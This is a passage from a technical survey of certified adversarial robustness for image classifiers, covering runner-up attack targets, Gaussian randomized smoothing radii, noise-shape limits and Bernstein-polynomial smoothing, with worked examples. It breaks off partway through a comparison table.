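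They also recorded which classes these perturbations led to and summarised the mix by its entropy, which is higher when more classes appear and when they appear more evenly. Training on adversarial examples raised the entropy for eight of the ten labels, so networks trained for robustness usually had a wider mix of classes close to an image. For cats the entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97, while for ships it fell from 1.74 to 1.39. These measurements don't show how the classes ranked by score, so the runner-up may still be the nearest for many images.

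Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested the runner-up as a target for two black-box attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, on an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training. Targeting the unaltered image's runner-up from the start succeeded on 79% of images with SimBA and 96% with Square Attack. Letting the attack run for a while before fixing on the leading wrong class succeeded on 80% and 96%. Targeting a random class succeeded on only 14% and 53%.

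With Square Attack, waiting only five steps before choosing the target raised the success rate to 99%. Early changes to the image sometimes moved a different class ahead of the original runner-up, and that class was then a better target. SimBA's small changes hardly altered the ranking, and the attack always targeted the original runner-up.

The runner-up was therefore a good target here, and much better than a random one. But success within the infinity-norm budget of 8/255 shows only that a class is within that distance. Tariolle and Yger acknowledge that a target chosen by geometry might allow a shorter path than any they tried. On two networks trained on adversarial examples, choosing a target made no significant difference, though that test used only 50 images. For most of those images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded.

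### The runner-up's gap as an estimate of distance

The runner-up's gap can still be informative when another class is nearer. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether images with a larger gap are also further from the decision boundary. They used networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated each image's infinity-norm distance to the boundary with an attack that searches for the closest adversarial example.

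For most networks the two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of up to 0.86, which means that in about 93% of image pairs the image with the larger gap was also farther from the boundary. The correlation was much weaker for two CIFAR-10 networks, both from research on training methods that try to enlarge the distance to the boundary directly.

Ngnawé and colleagues use the gap to flag fragile predictions without running an attack on each one. A high correlation is enough for this, but it doesn't show which class is nearest. The gaps to several rivals may shrink together as an image approaches the boundary, so the runner-up's gap can correlate with the distance to a different class.

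A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that ranking by score gap matches ranking by distance to the boundary, because an image with a small gap can still be far from the boundary if the scores barely change around it.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, correct the runner-up's gap for its slope. They deliberately mislabel a small share of the training images, giving each the runner-up label from a reference network. After training a new network on these data, they test how easily an attack can restore the original labels. To choose the images, they rank them by

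$$m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_1,$$

where m is the gap between the correct class and the runner-up, and ε is the infinity-norm budget. This estimates how much of the gap would remain after the best attack within the budget. It is negative exactly when the gap divided by the slope is less than ε.

However, this ranking can differ from a ranking by distance. With ε = 0.05, an image with a gap of 1 and a slope of 10 keeps an estimated gap of 0.5, and one with a gap of 0.3 and a slope of 2 keeps 0.2. The method ranks the second image ahead of the first, although the estimated distance is 0.15 for the second and 0.1 for the first.

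In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of the training images. The new network learned 98% of the false labels when they chose images by the corrected gap and 23% when they chose by the plain gap. Among the images whose false labels it had learned, an attack restored the original label in 64.3% of cases for the corrected gap and 62.6% for the plain gap. The average perturbation needed was 5.11/255 for the corrected gap and 4.53/255 for the plain gap. Correcting for the slope greatly changed which false labels the network learned, but it did not find images closer to the new network's boundary. The correction also applies only to the runner-up, so it cannot detect a third class with a larger gap and a steeper slope, such as C in the four-pixel example.

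## Gaussian smoothing: radii from class probabilities

Gaussian smoothing replaces a network's scores with new ones whose rate of change has a bound that depends only on the added noise. A certificate needs such a bound, and smoothing provides it for any base classifier, even one that returns only labels.

### Voting on noisy copies

To classify an input x, we make many noisy copies of it. In each copy, every coordinate gets its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. Its score for class c is the probability of a vote for c:

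$$p_c(x) = \mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where f is the base classifier. σ is the same for every input.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a 2-norm of about 0.5 × 388 = 194, while the certified radii are around 1. The base classifier therefore has to be trained on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images was correct and certified at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 on 41.4% of images, compared with 0.8% for ordinary training.

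The vote probabilities are continuous even if the base classifier's labels change abruptly. Suppose a base classifier labels a single pixel "cat" if its brightness is at most 0.5 and "dog" if it is higher. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a pixel of brightness x gets a "cat" vote with probability Φ((0.5 − x)/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. This probability falls gradually as x rises and equals one half at x = 0.5.

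In general, moving the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, while the regions that the base classifier assigns to each class stay where they are. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely if δ is small. The probability of landing in any fixed region, however jagged, changes by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

which goes to zero with δ. Each $p_c$ is therefore continuous, and every input with a sole winner has a positive radius. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the probabilities also have derivatives of every order, and that the derivatives at a single point determine the function everywhere.

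The same bound gives each probability a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ in the 2-norm. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the votes at x are 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% fox. Each probability changes by at most 0.8 per unit of distance, so cat's lead of 0.65 over dog shrinks by at most 1.6 per unit, which certifies a radius of about 0.41.

### The worst base classifier

Cohen and colleagues get a larger radius by finding the worst-case base classifier for a given perturbation δ. Suppose cat has probability at least $p_A$ at x and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Many base classifiers satisfy these bounds, and their votes at x + δ can differ.

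At a point z, the density of the noisy copies of x + δ, divided by the density of the noisy copies of x, is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \delta, z-x\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ and grows with that distance. Cat loses the most votes if its region consists of the points where the ratio is lowest, because those points become rarest after the move. Cat's region is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane, here one perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, proves that no other region of the same probability loses more votes.

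Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability $p_A$, the hyperplane must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from x, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ. Moving to x + δ brings the input closer to the hyperplane by $\|\delta\|_2$, so cat's probability there is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

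A rival gains the most votes if its region is a half-space on the far side. Its probability at x + δ is therefore at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

Cat stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which happens exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.8 and $p_B$ = 0.15, the radius is 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036), or about 0.47. At that distance, cat and dog each get about 46% of the votes in the worst case.

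If we know only $p_A$, we can use $1 - p_A$ as an upper bound on $p_B$, because the probabilities of the other classes sum to $1 - p_A$. Substituting this bound for $p_B$ simplifies the formula to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is about 0.42 here.

Checking the runner-up covers every rival here, as the previous section explained. In the example, fox has a probability of 5%, so it is at least 0.62 away. Fox may still be the nearest class, because dog's actual distance can be much more than 0.47, but neither class can win within 0.47.

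The radius grows in proportion to σ if the probabilities stay the same, but more noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 1 used σ = 0.5. It was correct on 57% of images and certified at that radius on 37%. Their best model for a radius of 3 used σ = 1 and was correct on 44% and certified on 12%.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute the vote probabilities of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to count its votes. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which exceeds the true value with probability at most 0.1%. They set $p_B$ to one minus that bound, and abstain if the bound is one half or less.

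The guarantee is probabilistic. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label and a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label is not constant. This chance comes from the random noise used in certification, and using more copies doesn't lower it. More copies do bring the confidence bound closer to the true probability, which makes the radius larger. If 80% of the copies vote for cat and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.20 with 100 copies and 0.414 with 100,000, compared with 0.421 for the exact probability.

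The number of copies, n, also limits the certified radius, and this limit rises very slowly with n. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ at the 0.1% level is $0.001^{1/n}$. For n = 100,000 this gives a certified radius of about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that returns cat everywhere, whose true radius is infinite.

Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction alone needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

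An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which may leave cat with just over half of the votes. The theorem guarantees that the exact smoothed classifier still returns cat, but a system that counts a limited number of votes will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which cat keeps a clear margin.

### No larger region follows from two probabilities

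Cohen and colleagues show that their radius is tight by using the half-spaces in the proof to define a base classifier. If $p_A + p_B \le 1$, which ensures that the two half-spaces don't overlap, then for every δ with a 2-norm above R, some base classifier has exactly these probabilities at x, but its smoothed version no longer returns cat at x + δ.

If we know only the two probabilities, we therefore can't rule out a label change at any point farther than R from the input. The region we can certify is exactly the 2-norm ball of radius R.

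A particular smoothed classifier can be stable well beyond its certified radius. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns dog between −0.61 and 0.61 and cat everywhere else. At zero, cat gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But dog's share is highest at zero, where it is only 46%, so the smoothed label is cat everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The certified radius is exact when the base classifier has two classes and a flat boundary.

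### The largest ball in other norms

To state the guarantee in another p-norm, we need the largest p-norm ball that fits inside the 2-norm ball of radius R. If p is at most 2, the norm inequalities show that a p-norm ball of radius R fits. No larger one does, because a change to a single coordinate has the same size in both norms.

If p is above 2, a change spread evenly over all d coordinates sets the limit, and the radius is

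$$r_p = \frac{R}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}.$$

A radius of 0.47 on a CIFAR-10 image becomes 0.063 for p = 4 and about 2.2/255 for p = infinity.

By the tightness theorem, these are the largest radii that follow from the two probabilities under Gaussian noise. The 1-norm radius is again 0.47.

### Would different noise do better?

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that for p above 2 the answer is mostly no. They assume that each coordinate gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, with mean zero, variance σ² and continuous support. If $p_1 \ge 1/2$ is the top probability, $p_2$ is the runner-up's and $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$, then the largest p-norm radius that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities is at most

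$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\;d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the sum's standard deviation is only σ√d. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd. An ε of about σ/√d is therefore enough to overcome the noise, whatever the noise distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far from its mean, then gives the formula.

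In the example with 80% and 15%, the limit is $0.85/d^{1/2-1/p}$, compared with $0.47/d^{1/2-1/p}$ for Gaussian noise. So no other noise of this kind and variance can improve on the Gaussian radius by more than a factor of 1.8. For the infinity-norm on CIFAR-10, the limit is 3.9/255 and the Gaussian radius is 2.2/255.

The factor grows as $p_1$ approaches 1, because Chebyshev's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove a second limit for generalised Gaussian noise, a family that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise. This limit stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian radius when $p_1$ is high.

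Noise that is uniform on a cube gives a much smaller infinity-norm radius than Gaussian noise. If each coordinate's noise lies between −b and b, the p-norm radius is below $2b/d^{1-1/p}$ whatever the class probabilities are. If the uniform noise has the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, its infinity-norm radius on CIFAR-10 is less than 0.15/255.

These limits hold for a fixed noise level, but larger images can tolerate more noise. If a photograph has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels recovers the smaller picture and divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. √d is also four times as large, so higher resolution by itself leaves the infinity-norm radius about the same.

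### Matching the noise to the norm

For p = 1, the best noise is uniform on a cube. If each coordinate's noise lies between −λ and λ, shifting the cube by δ moves at most a fraction $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of its volume outside its old position. Cat's probability can fall by at most that fraction, so cat keeps more than half of the votes if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda\left(p_A - \tfrac12\right).$$

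Uniform noise on [−λ, λ] in each coordinate has the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 when λ is about 0.87. With $p_A$ = 0.8, the 1-norm radius is then 0.52 for uniform noise, compared with 0.42 for Gaussian noise. But the Gaussian radius is larger if $p_A$ is above about 0.93.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) works out the best shape of noise distribution for several norms, where "shape" means the surfaces on which the density is constant. The best shape is a cube for the 1-norm and a sphere for the 2-norm. For the infinity-norm, it is a diamond in two dimensions and a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces in three. In high dimensions, the infinity-norm shape is too complicated to sample from, but a sphere is a good approximation. The best shapes are all Wulff crystals, which physicists introduced in 1901 to describe how crystals minimise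 their surface energy.

The proof of optimality covers only inputs where the top class has barely more than half of the votes. In experiments, the shapes also worked well for other inputs. The table shows the share of images that Yang and colleagues certified as correct in the 1-norm with uniform noise and with the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

| Dataset | 1-norm radius | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
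|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 39% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 40% | 49% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 14% | 25% |

For the 2-norm, other spherical noise distributions performed about as well as the Gaussian but did not beat it. For the infinity-norm, spherical noise beat cube-shaped and diamond-shaped noise.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit for every noise distribution, including ones that change from input to input. Their theorem requires that some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 or more after smoothing. Otherwise, noise so wide that every image looks alike could give an enormous radius. Under this condition, if the top class has only slightly more than half of the votes, the guaranteed radius is at most a constant times the smaller of 1 and $d^{1/p-1/2}$.

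This result is more general than that of Kumar and colleagues, but it doesn't specify the constant, so we can't use it to calculate the largest possible radius for a given photograph. It shows that Gaussian noise has the best possible dependence on d for every p from 1 to infinity. Even in the 1-norm and 2-norm, the guaranteed radius can't grow with d. The certified 1-norm radii in the table are consistent with this, as they are similar on the two datasets although an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many colour values.

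### Using the gradient as well

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote probabilities at x. The votes also contain information about how those probabilities change near x. Mohapatra and colleagues use the gradient of the top class's probability, without changing the base classifier or the noise. This gradient is the average of $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ over all noisy copies, with copies that vote for another class counted as zero.

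If cat has 80% of the votes, the gradient is steepest when cat's region is a half-space. A smaller gradient rules out that worst case. If the gradient is zero, the worst remaining region for cat is a slab centred on x, with other classes on both sides. For σ = 0.5, the equations of Mohapatra and colleagues then give a 2-norm radius of about 0.63 instead of 0.42. The gradient is also zero in the one-dimensional example where cat had 54% of the votes, and the certified radius there rises from 0.1 to 0.43, although the true radius is infinite.

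A steep gradient is useful too. If it has the largest possible size, the region labelled cat must be a half-space, apart from a set of probability zero. We then know the classifier exactly, so we can certify everything on cat's side of the boundary. The 2-norm radius is still 0.42, because the boundary is that close in one direction, but radii in other norms may increase. For example, if the gradient points along a single coordinate, the infinity-norm radius is also 0.42, whereas the two probabilities alone would give 0.42/√d, which is 55 times smaller on CIFAR-10.

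The earlier limits don't apply here because they give the largest radius that is safe for every base classifier with the given probabilities, including one that adds up all the coordinates. In the last example, the gradient shows that the base classifier isn't of that kind. With all the higher derivatives as well, one could in principle reconstruct the smoothed classifier and find the exact region where cat keeps more than half of the votes.

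Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that estimating the whole gradient directly would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet photograph. Their certificates need only certain norms of the gradient, and they designed estimators for some of these that need fewer copies. The 1-norm radius requires the gradient's 2-norm and largest coordinate, which they estimated from 200,000 copies on CIFAR-10. The infinity-norm radius requires the gradient's 1-norm, and the number of copies needed to estimate it still grows in proportion to d.

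Certified accuracy followed the same pattern. It rose substantially for 2-norm attacks that can change only the red channel and in the 1-norm, though the 1-norm results stayed below those for uniform noise. The gain was marginal for general 2-norm attacks, and small in the infinity-norm even with 4,000,000 copies. So it is possible to get around the limits, but doing so hasn't yet produced large infinity-norm radii.

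### Discarding some of the copies

Some systems count only the noisy copies that pass a filter, such as a minimum confidence. Filtering can raise the winning class's share of the vote. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that using this higher share in the radius formula can certify a ball in which the label changes.

In their example, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1, and labels those below −1 as class 0 and those above 1 as class 1. At −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

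The half-space argument bounds the probability of a fixed region. It doesn't apply to a class's share of the votes that remain after some copies are discarded, because that share is a ratio of two probabilities and its denominator also changes when the input moves. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes this. Class 0 then has 18.4% and class 1 has 13.6%, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

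If the filter keeps a convex set of points, such as the cube of valid images, the ordinary formula holds with the shares of the remaining votes. For an arbitrary filter, those shares and σ don't guarantee any positive radius. Each input still has a positive radius, because the filtered shares are continuous, but for any proposed positive radius, some filter with the same shares has a closer boundary.

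Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 model from AuditVotes, a smoothing system whose certificate uses the shares directly. They used σ = 0.25 and kept only copies on which the base classifier's confidence was above 0.9. At a 2-norm radius of 0.5, 60.1% of images counted as correct and certified under the invalid formula, compared with 32.0% under the valid calculation and 39.2% for smoothing without a filter. In a separate sample of 128 images, they confirmed 12 label changes inside the reported radii.

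A better bound is possible for some non-convex filters. Khilji and colleagues chose one for which they could prove that the filtered noise is no more spread out in any direction than the original Gaussian. Using this fact raised the number of images certified at radius 0.2 from 725 to 892 out of 2,000, still fewer than the 948 certified by smoothing without the filter.

### Images together with text

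An attacker may be able to change both an image and its accompanying text. Separate certificates for the two don't cover changes to both at once. Suppose a change to the image can lower the probability of the predicted class from 80% to just above 50%, and changing one word can lower it by 10 percentage points. Neither change alone alters the label, but the two together can.

One way to combine the guarantees is to subtract the effect of the word first, which leaves a class probability of 70%. With σ = 0.5, the image's 2-norm radius then falls from 0.42 to 0.26. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds the worst case for both changes together, which can give a larger radius. It applies the half-space argument to the combined noise. For each allowed change to the text, the worst base classifier has a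 single threshold on the combined density ratio, and a one-dimensional search finds that threshold.

This result can be applied to filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and image. Such a filter can flag an input whenever the unsafe class has more than a share τ of the votes, even if τ is less than half. If the text is unchanged, the image radius is then $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 1.06. Lowering τ increases the radius, but the guarantee covers only the decision to flag, and the filter also flags more harmless inputs.

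### Cheaper certificates and weaker guarantees

Two other papers from 2026 reduce the computation needed to count votes, but their guarantees differ from that of Cohen and colleagues. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* approximates the network near the input by a linear function and calculates an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise. It then samples from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. This cut the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

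However, the confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution, not to the network's real votes on noisy copies. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and σ = 0.5, the method gives 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while counting real votes gives 0.8%. At radius zero, the figures are 85.4% and 8.4%. The approximation evidently describes a different classifier from the one that uses real votes, so the method does not prove its radii for the latter.

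Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, relax the guarantee by replacing the certificate with a test that needs only one noisy copy. They use unlabelled images to choose how strict the test should be, so that on average over future images, at most 5% are approved even though an attacker has changed their label.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a 2-norm radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The faster test passed 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Using the full certificate only on images that failed the test raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image. The share exceeds 70.1% because some images pass the test but would fail the full certificate. The 5% limit is an average over images, so an image that passes only the test has no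 certified radius of its own.

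## Bernstein smoothing: a deterministic smoothed classifier

Gaussian smoothing estimates its scores from randomly perturbed copies of an input, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Kao and colleagues avoid this by averaging over a fixed, finite set of points with weights given by a formula, so the same input always gets the same scores. However, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so the method can smooth a classifier that takes five numbers but not one that takes thousands of pixels.

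### Coin tosses in place of noise

Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. We toss a coin n times that lands heads with probability x, and give the base classifier the share of heads instead of x. The smoothed score of a class is the average of its base score f over all possible results:

$$B_n(f;x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\tfrac{S}{n}\right)\right] = \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\binom{n}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-k},$$

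where S is the number of heads. Nobody has to toss the coin. The share of heads can take only n + 1 values, so a program can add up n + 1 terms and get the exact average. The sum is a polynomial in x, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n.

Bernstein used these polynomials in 1912 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (Konstantopoulos, Yuan and Zazanis, 2016) retells his argument. As the number of tosses grows, the share of heads concentrates around x, so the average approaches f(x) if f is continuous.

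A higher degree therefore smooths less. Suppose a base classifier labels a pixel cat up to a brightness of 0.3 and dog above that. At degree 1, the smoothed classifier uses only the base labels at 0 and 1, and its own label changes at 0.5. The change occurs at about 0.355 at degree 10 and about 0.306 at degree 100.

The amount of smoothing also depends on the input, whereas Gaussian noise has the same spread everywhere. The share of heads has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x(1-x)/n}$, which is largest at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1, where the smoothed score equals the base score.

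### Why the method needs so few features

With d coordinates, each one gets its own coin and its own n tosses:

$$B_n(f;x) = \sum_{k_1=0}^{n}\cdots\sum_{k_d=0}^{n} f\left(\tfrac{k_1}{n},\dots,\tfrac{k_d}{n}\right)\prod_{j=1}^{d}\binom{n}{k_j}x_j^{k_j}(1-x_j)^{n-k_j}.$$

The base classifier now has to score $(n+1)^d$ grid points for each of K classes, which takes on the order of $K n^d$ computations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even degree 1 would need $2^{3072}$ points, a number with 925 digits.

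Kao and colleagues therefore split the network in two. The first part, the feature extractor, compresses the image to a few numbers between 0 and 1. The second part turns these features into class scores, and they smooth only this part. With five features, the grid has 32 points at degree 1 and 32,768 at degree 7. The grid is the same for every image, so the class scores at its points need to be computed only once.

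They chose five features because five and six gave the best certified accuracy in their tests, and five took less time. They report that the compression lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Five features are still too many for a close approximation in the worst case. If f has Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm, the smoothed score differs from f by at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

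as *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (2021) shows. With L = 1 and d = 5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes degree 125 and a grid of about 32 billion points. Kao and colleagues used degrees 1 to 7, where this bound guarantees little, so the accuracy of the smoothed classifier has to be measured.

### Accuracy in the 2020 experiments

The table shows the share of unaltered test images that each classifier labelled correctly.

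| Degree | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 98.50% | 95.07% | 87.6% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 57.09% | 78.31% | 87.4% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 77.51% | 94.03% | 86.8% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 98.29% | 94.59% | 87.2% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 98.51% | 94.82% | 87.4% | 60.6% |
| 7 | 98.50% | 94.91% | 87.4% | not reported |

SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. On three of the four datasets, accuracy drops sharply with degree 1, but degree 3 recovers most of the loss. On CIFAR-10 the degree hardly matters. Accuracy there ranges from 86.8% to 87.4%, a difference of three images out of the 500 tested.

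Kao and colleagues don't explain why CIFAR-10 is different. At degree 1 the smoothed classifier depends only on the base scores at the corners of the feature cube, which may work well if most images' features are close to a corner. On CIFAR-100, five features give only 32 corners for 100 classes, so most classes can't have the top score at any corner.

The CIFAR-10 network had already lost accuracy before smoothing. An ordinary network reached 93.7%. Rescaling its layers so that none stretches distances reduced this to 93.5%, and training on adversarial examples reduced it to 87.6%.

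On CIFAR-10, smoothing slightly lowered accuracy under attack, from 63.6% to between 62.6% and 63.2% with an infinity-norm budget of 2/255. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, smoothing at degree 3 raised accuracy from 52.25% to 61.33%. The CIFAR-100 attacks look poorly tuned, because a 20-step attack reduced the unsmoothed network's accuracy only to 38.4%, while a single-step attack with the same budget reduced it to 33.6%. Kao and colleagues present their method as a way to certify a classifier, not as a defence. The smoothed scores have exact gradients, and an attacker can follow these gradients as easily as those of the base classifier.

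### A certificate from shared coin tosses

Kao and colleagues search for the decision boundary with a numerical solver and give no formula for a certified radius. We can derive a formula with an elementary argument when the base scores are between 0 and 1.

For each feature j, we draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and count how many are at most $x_j$. Each number has probability $x_j$ of being counted, so the count has the same distribution as the number of heads in n flips of a coin with that probability of heads. We then reuse the same random numbers for the perturbed input x + δ. The count for feature j changes only if at least one of the n numbers lies between $x_j$ and $x_j + \delta_j$, which has probability at most $n|\delta_j|$. The probability that any of the d counts changes is therefore at most $n\|\delta\|_1$.

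If no count changes, the base classifier gets the same grid point both times. If one does, its score changes by at most 1. On average,

$$|B_n(f;x+\delta) - B_n(f;x)| \;\le\; n\,\|\delta\|_1.$$

Probabilists call this technique coupling. Czudek (2016), in *Bernstein and Kantorovich polynomials diminish the Λ-variation*, uses the same shared random numbers to show that a function's Bernstein polynomials never fluctuate more in total than the function itself. Czudek credits Lindvall with first using coupling to study these polynomials.

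The top score can fall by $n\|\delta\|_1$ while another rises by as much. A gap of m between the top score and the runner-up's therefore gives a certified 1-norm radius of

$$\frac{m}{2n}.$$

Since $\|\delta\|_1 \le d^{\,1-1/p}\|\delta\|_p$, the certified radius in the p-norm is

$$\frac{m}{2n\,d^{\,1-1/p}}.$$

These radii hold against every class because all classes share the same slope bound. They are distances between features, so a 2-norm radius carries over to the image only if the feature extractor never increases 2-norm distances.

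The bound is weak at high degrees. The gap can't exceed 1, so at degree 7 with five features the certified radius is at most 0.071 in the 1-norm, 0.032 in the 2-norm and 0.014 in the infinity-norm. No slope bound smaller than n works for every base classifier, because the smoothed score has slope n at x = 0 when the base score is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1/n.

If the base classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant L below n in the 1-norm, L can replace n in the formula, which strengthens the guarantee. The expected 1-norm distance between the two grid points is exactly $\|\delta\|_1$, so the smoothed scores also have Lipschitz constant L.

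The scores on the grid can also tighten the bound. Konstantopoulos and colleagues give the derivative for one coordinate:

$$\frac{d}{dx}B_n(f;x) = n\,\mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\tfrac{S'+1}{n}\right) - f\left(\tfrac{S'}{n}\right)\right],$$

where S' is the number of heads in n − 1 tosses. The slope is n times an average difference between neighbouring grid points, so it is at most n times the largest such difference. With several features, the same bound applies along each one. We can also apply it directly to the difference between two classes' scores, and those scores don't have to lie between 0 and 1. This matters here because Kao and colleagues smooth the network's raw scores.

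### Checking the corners at degree 1

At degree 1 we can find the exact infinity-norm radius. Each coin lands once, so the grid points are the $2^d$ corners of the feature cube, and the smoothed score is

$$B_1(f;x) = \sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^d} f(v)\prod_{j=1}^{d} x_j^{v_j}(1-x_j)^{1-v_j}.$$

This is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. The predicted class's lead over any other class is the difference of two such functions, so it is also linear in each feature.

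The infinity-norm ball of radius r around x is a box. With the other features fixed, the lead is a linear function of each feature, so it is lowest at one end of that feature's range. From any point in the box, we can therefore move each feature in turn to one end of its range without increasing the lead, until we reach a corner. This means the smallest lead in the box is at a corner.

To test a radius r, we clip the box to the feature cube $[0,1]^d$ and compute the lead over each of the K − 1 rivals at all $2^d$ corners. With five features and ten classes, that is 288 numbers. If all of them are positive, the label is constant throughout the box. If one is zero or negative, the label ties or changes at that corner. Each test halves the range of possible radii, so 20 tests find the true radius to within a millionth.

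An infinity-norm radius is valid in every p-norm, so the corner check also provides a certificate in the other norms. The argument doesn't give exact radii there because the balls in those norms generally aren't boxes.

### An example with two features

Let the base classifier vote for class A at the corner (0, 0), for B at (1, 0), and for C at (0, 1) and (1, 1). At degree 1, an input $(x_1, x_2)$ has smoothed scores of

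$$A = (1-x_1)(1-x_2), \qquad B = x_1(1-x_2), \qquad C = x_2.$$

At (0.32, 0.18) these are about 0.558, 0.262 and 0.180, so the predicted class is A and the runner-up is B. The gap is 0.295.

A and B tie where $x_1 = 0.5$, which is 0.18 away in every norm. C has a curved boundary with A. The nearest tie with C is about 0.21 away in the 2-norm and 0.22 in the 1-norm, so B is nearer in both. In the infinity-norm, an attacker can raise both features at once, which lowers A's score twice over and raises C's. A and C then tie when

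$$(0.68-r)(0.82-r) = 0.18 + r,$$

which gives r ≈ 0.161. C is therefore the nearest class in the infinity-norm, although its score is the lowest of the three.

The table compares the true radii with the coupling bound and with the tighter version that uses the scores on the grid.

| Norm | Coupling bound | Using the grid scores | True radius | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.18 | B |
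| 2-norm | 0.104 | 0.132 | 0.18 | B |
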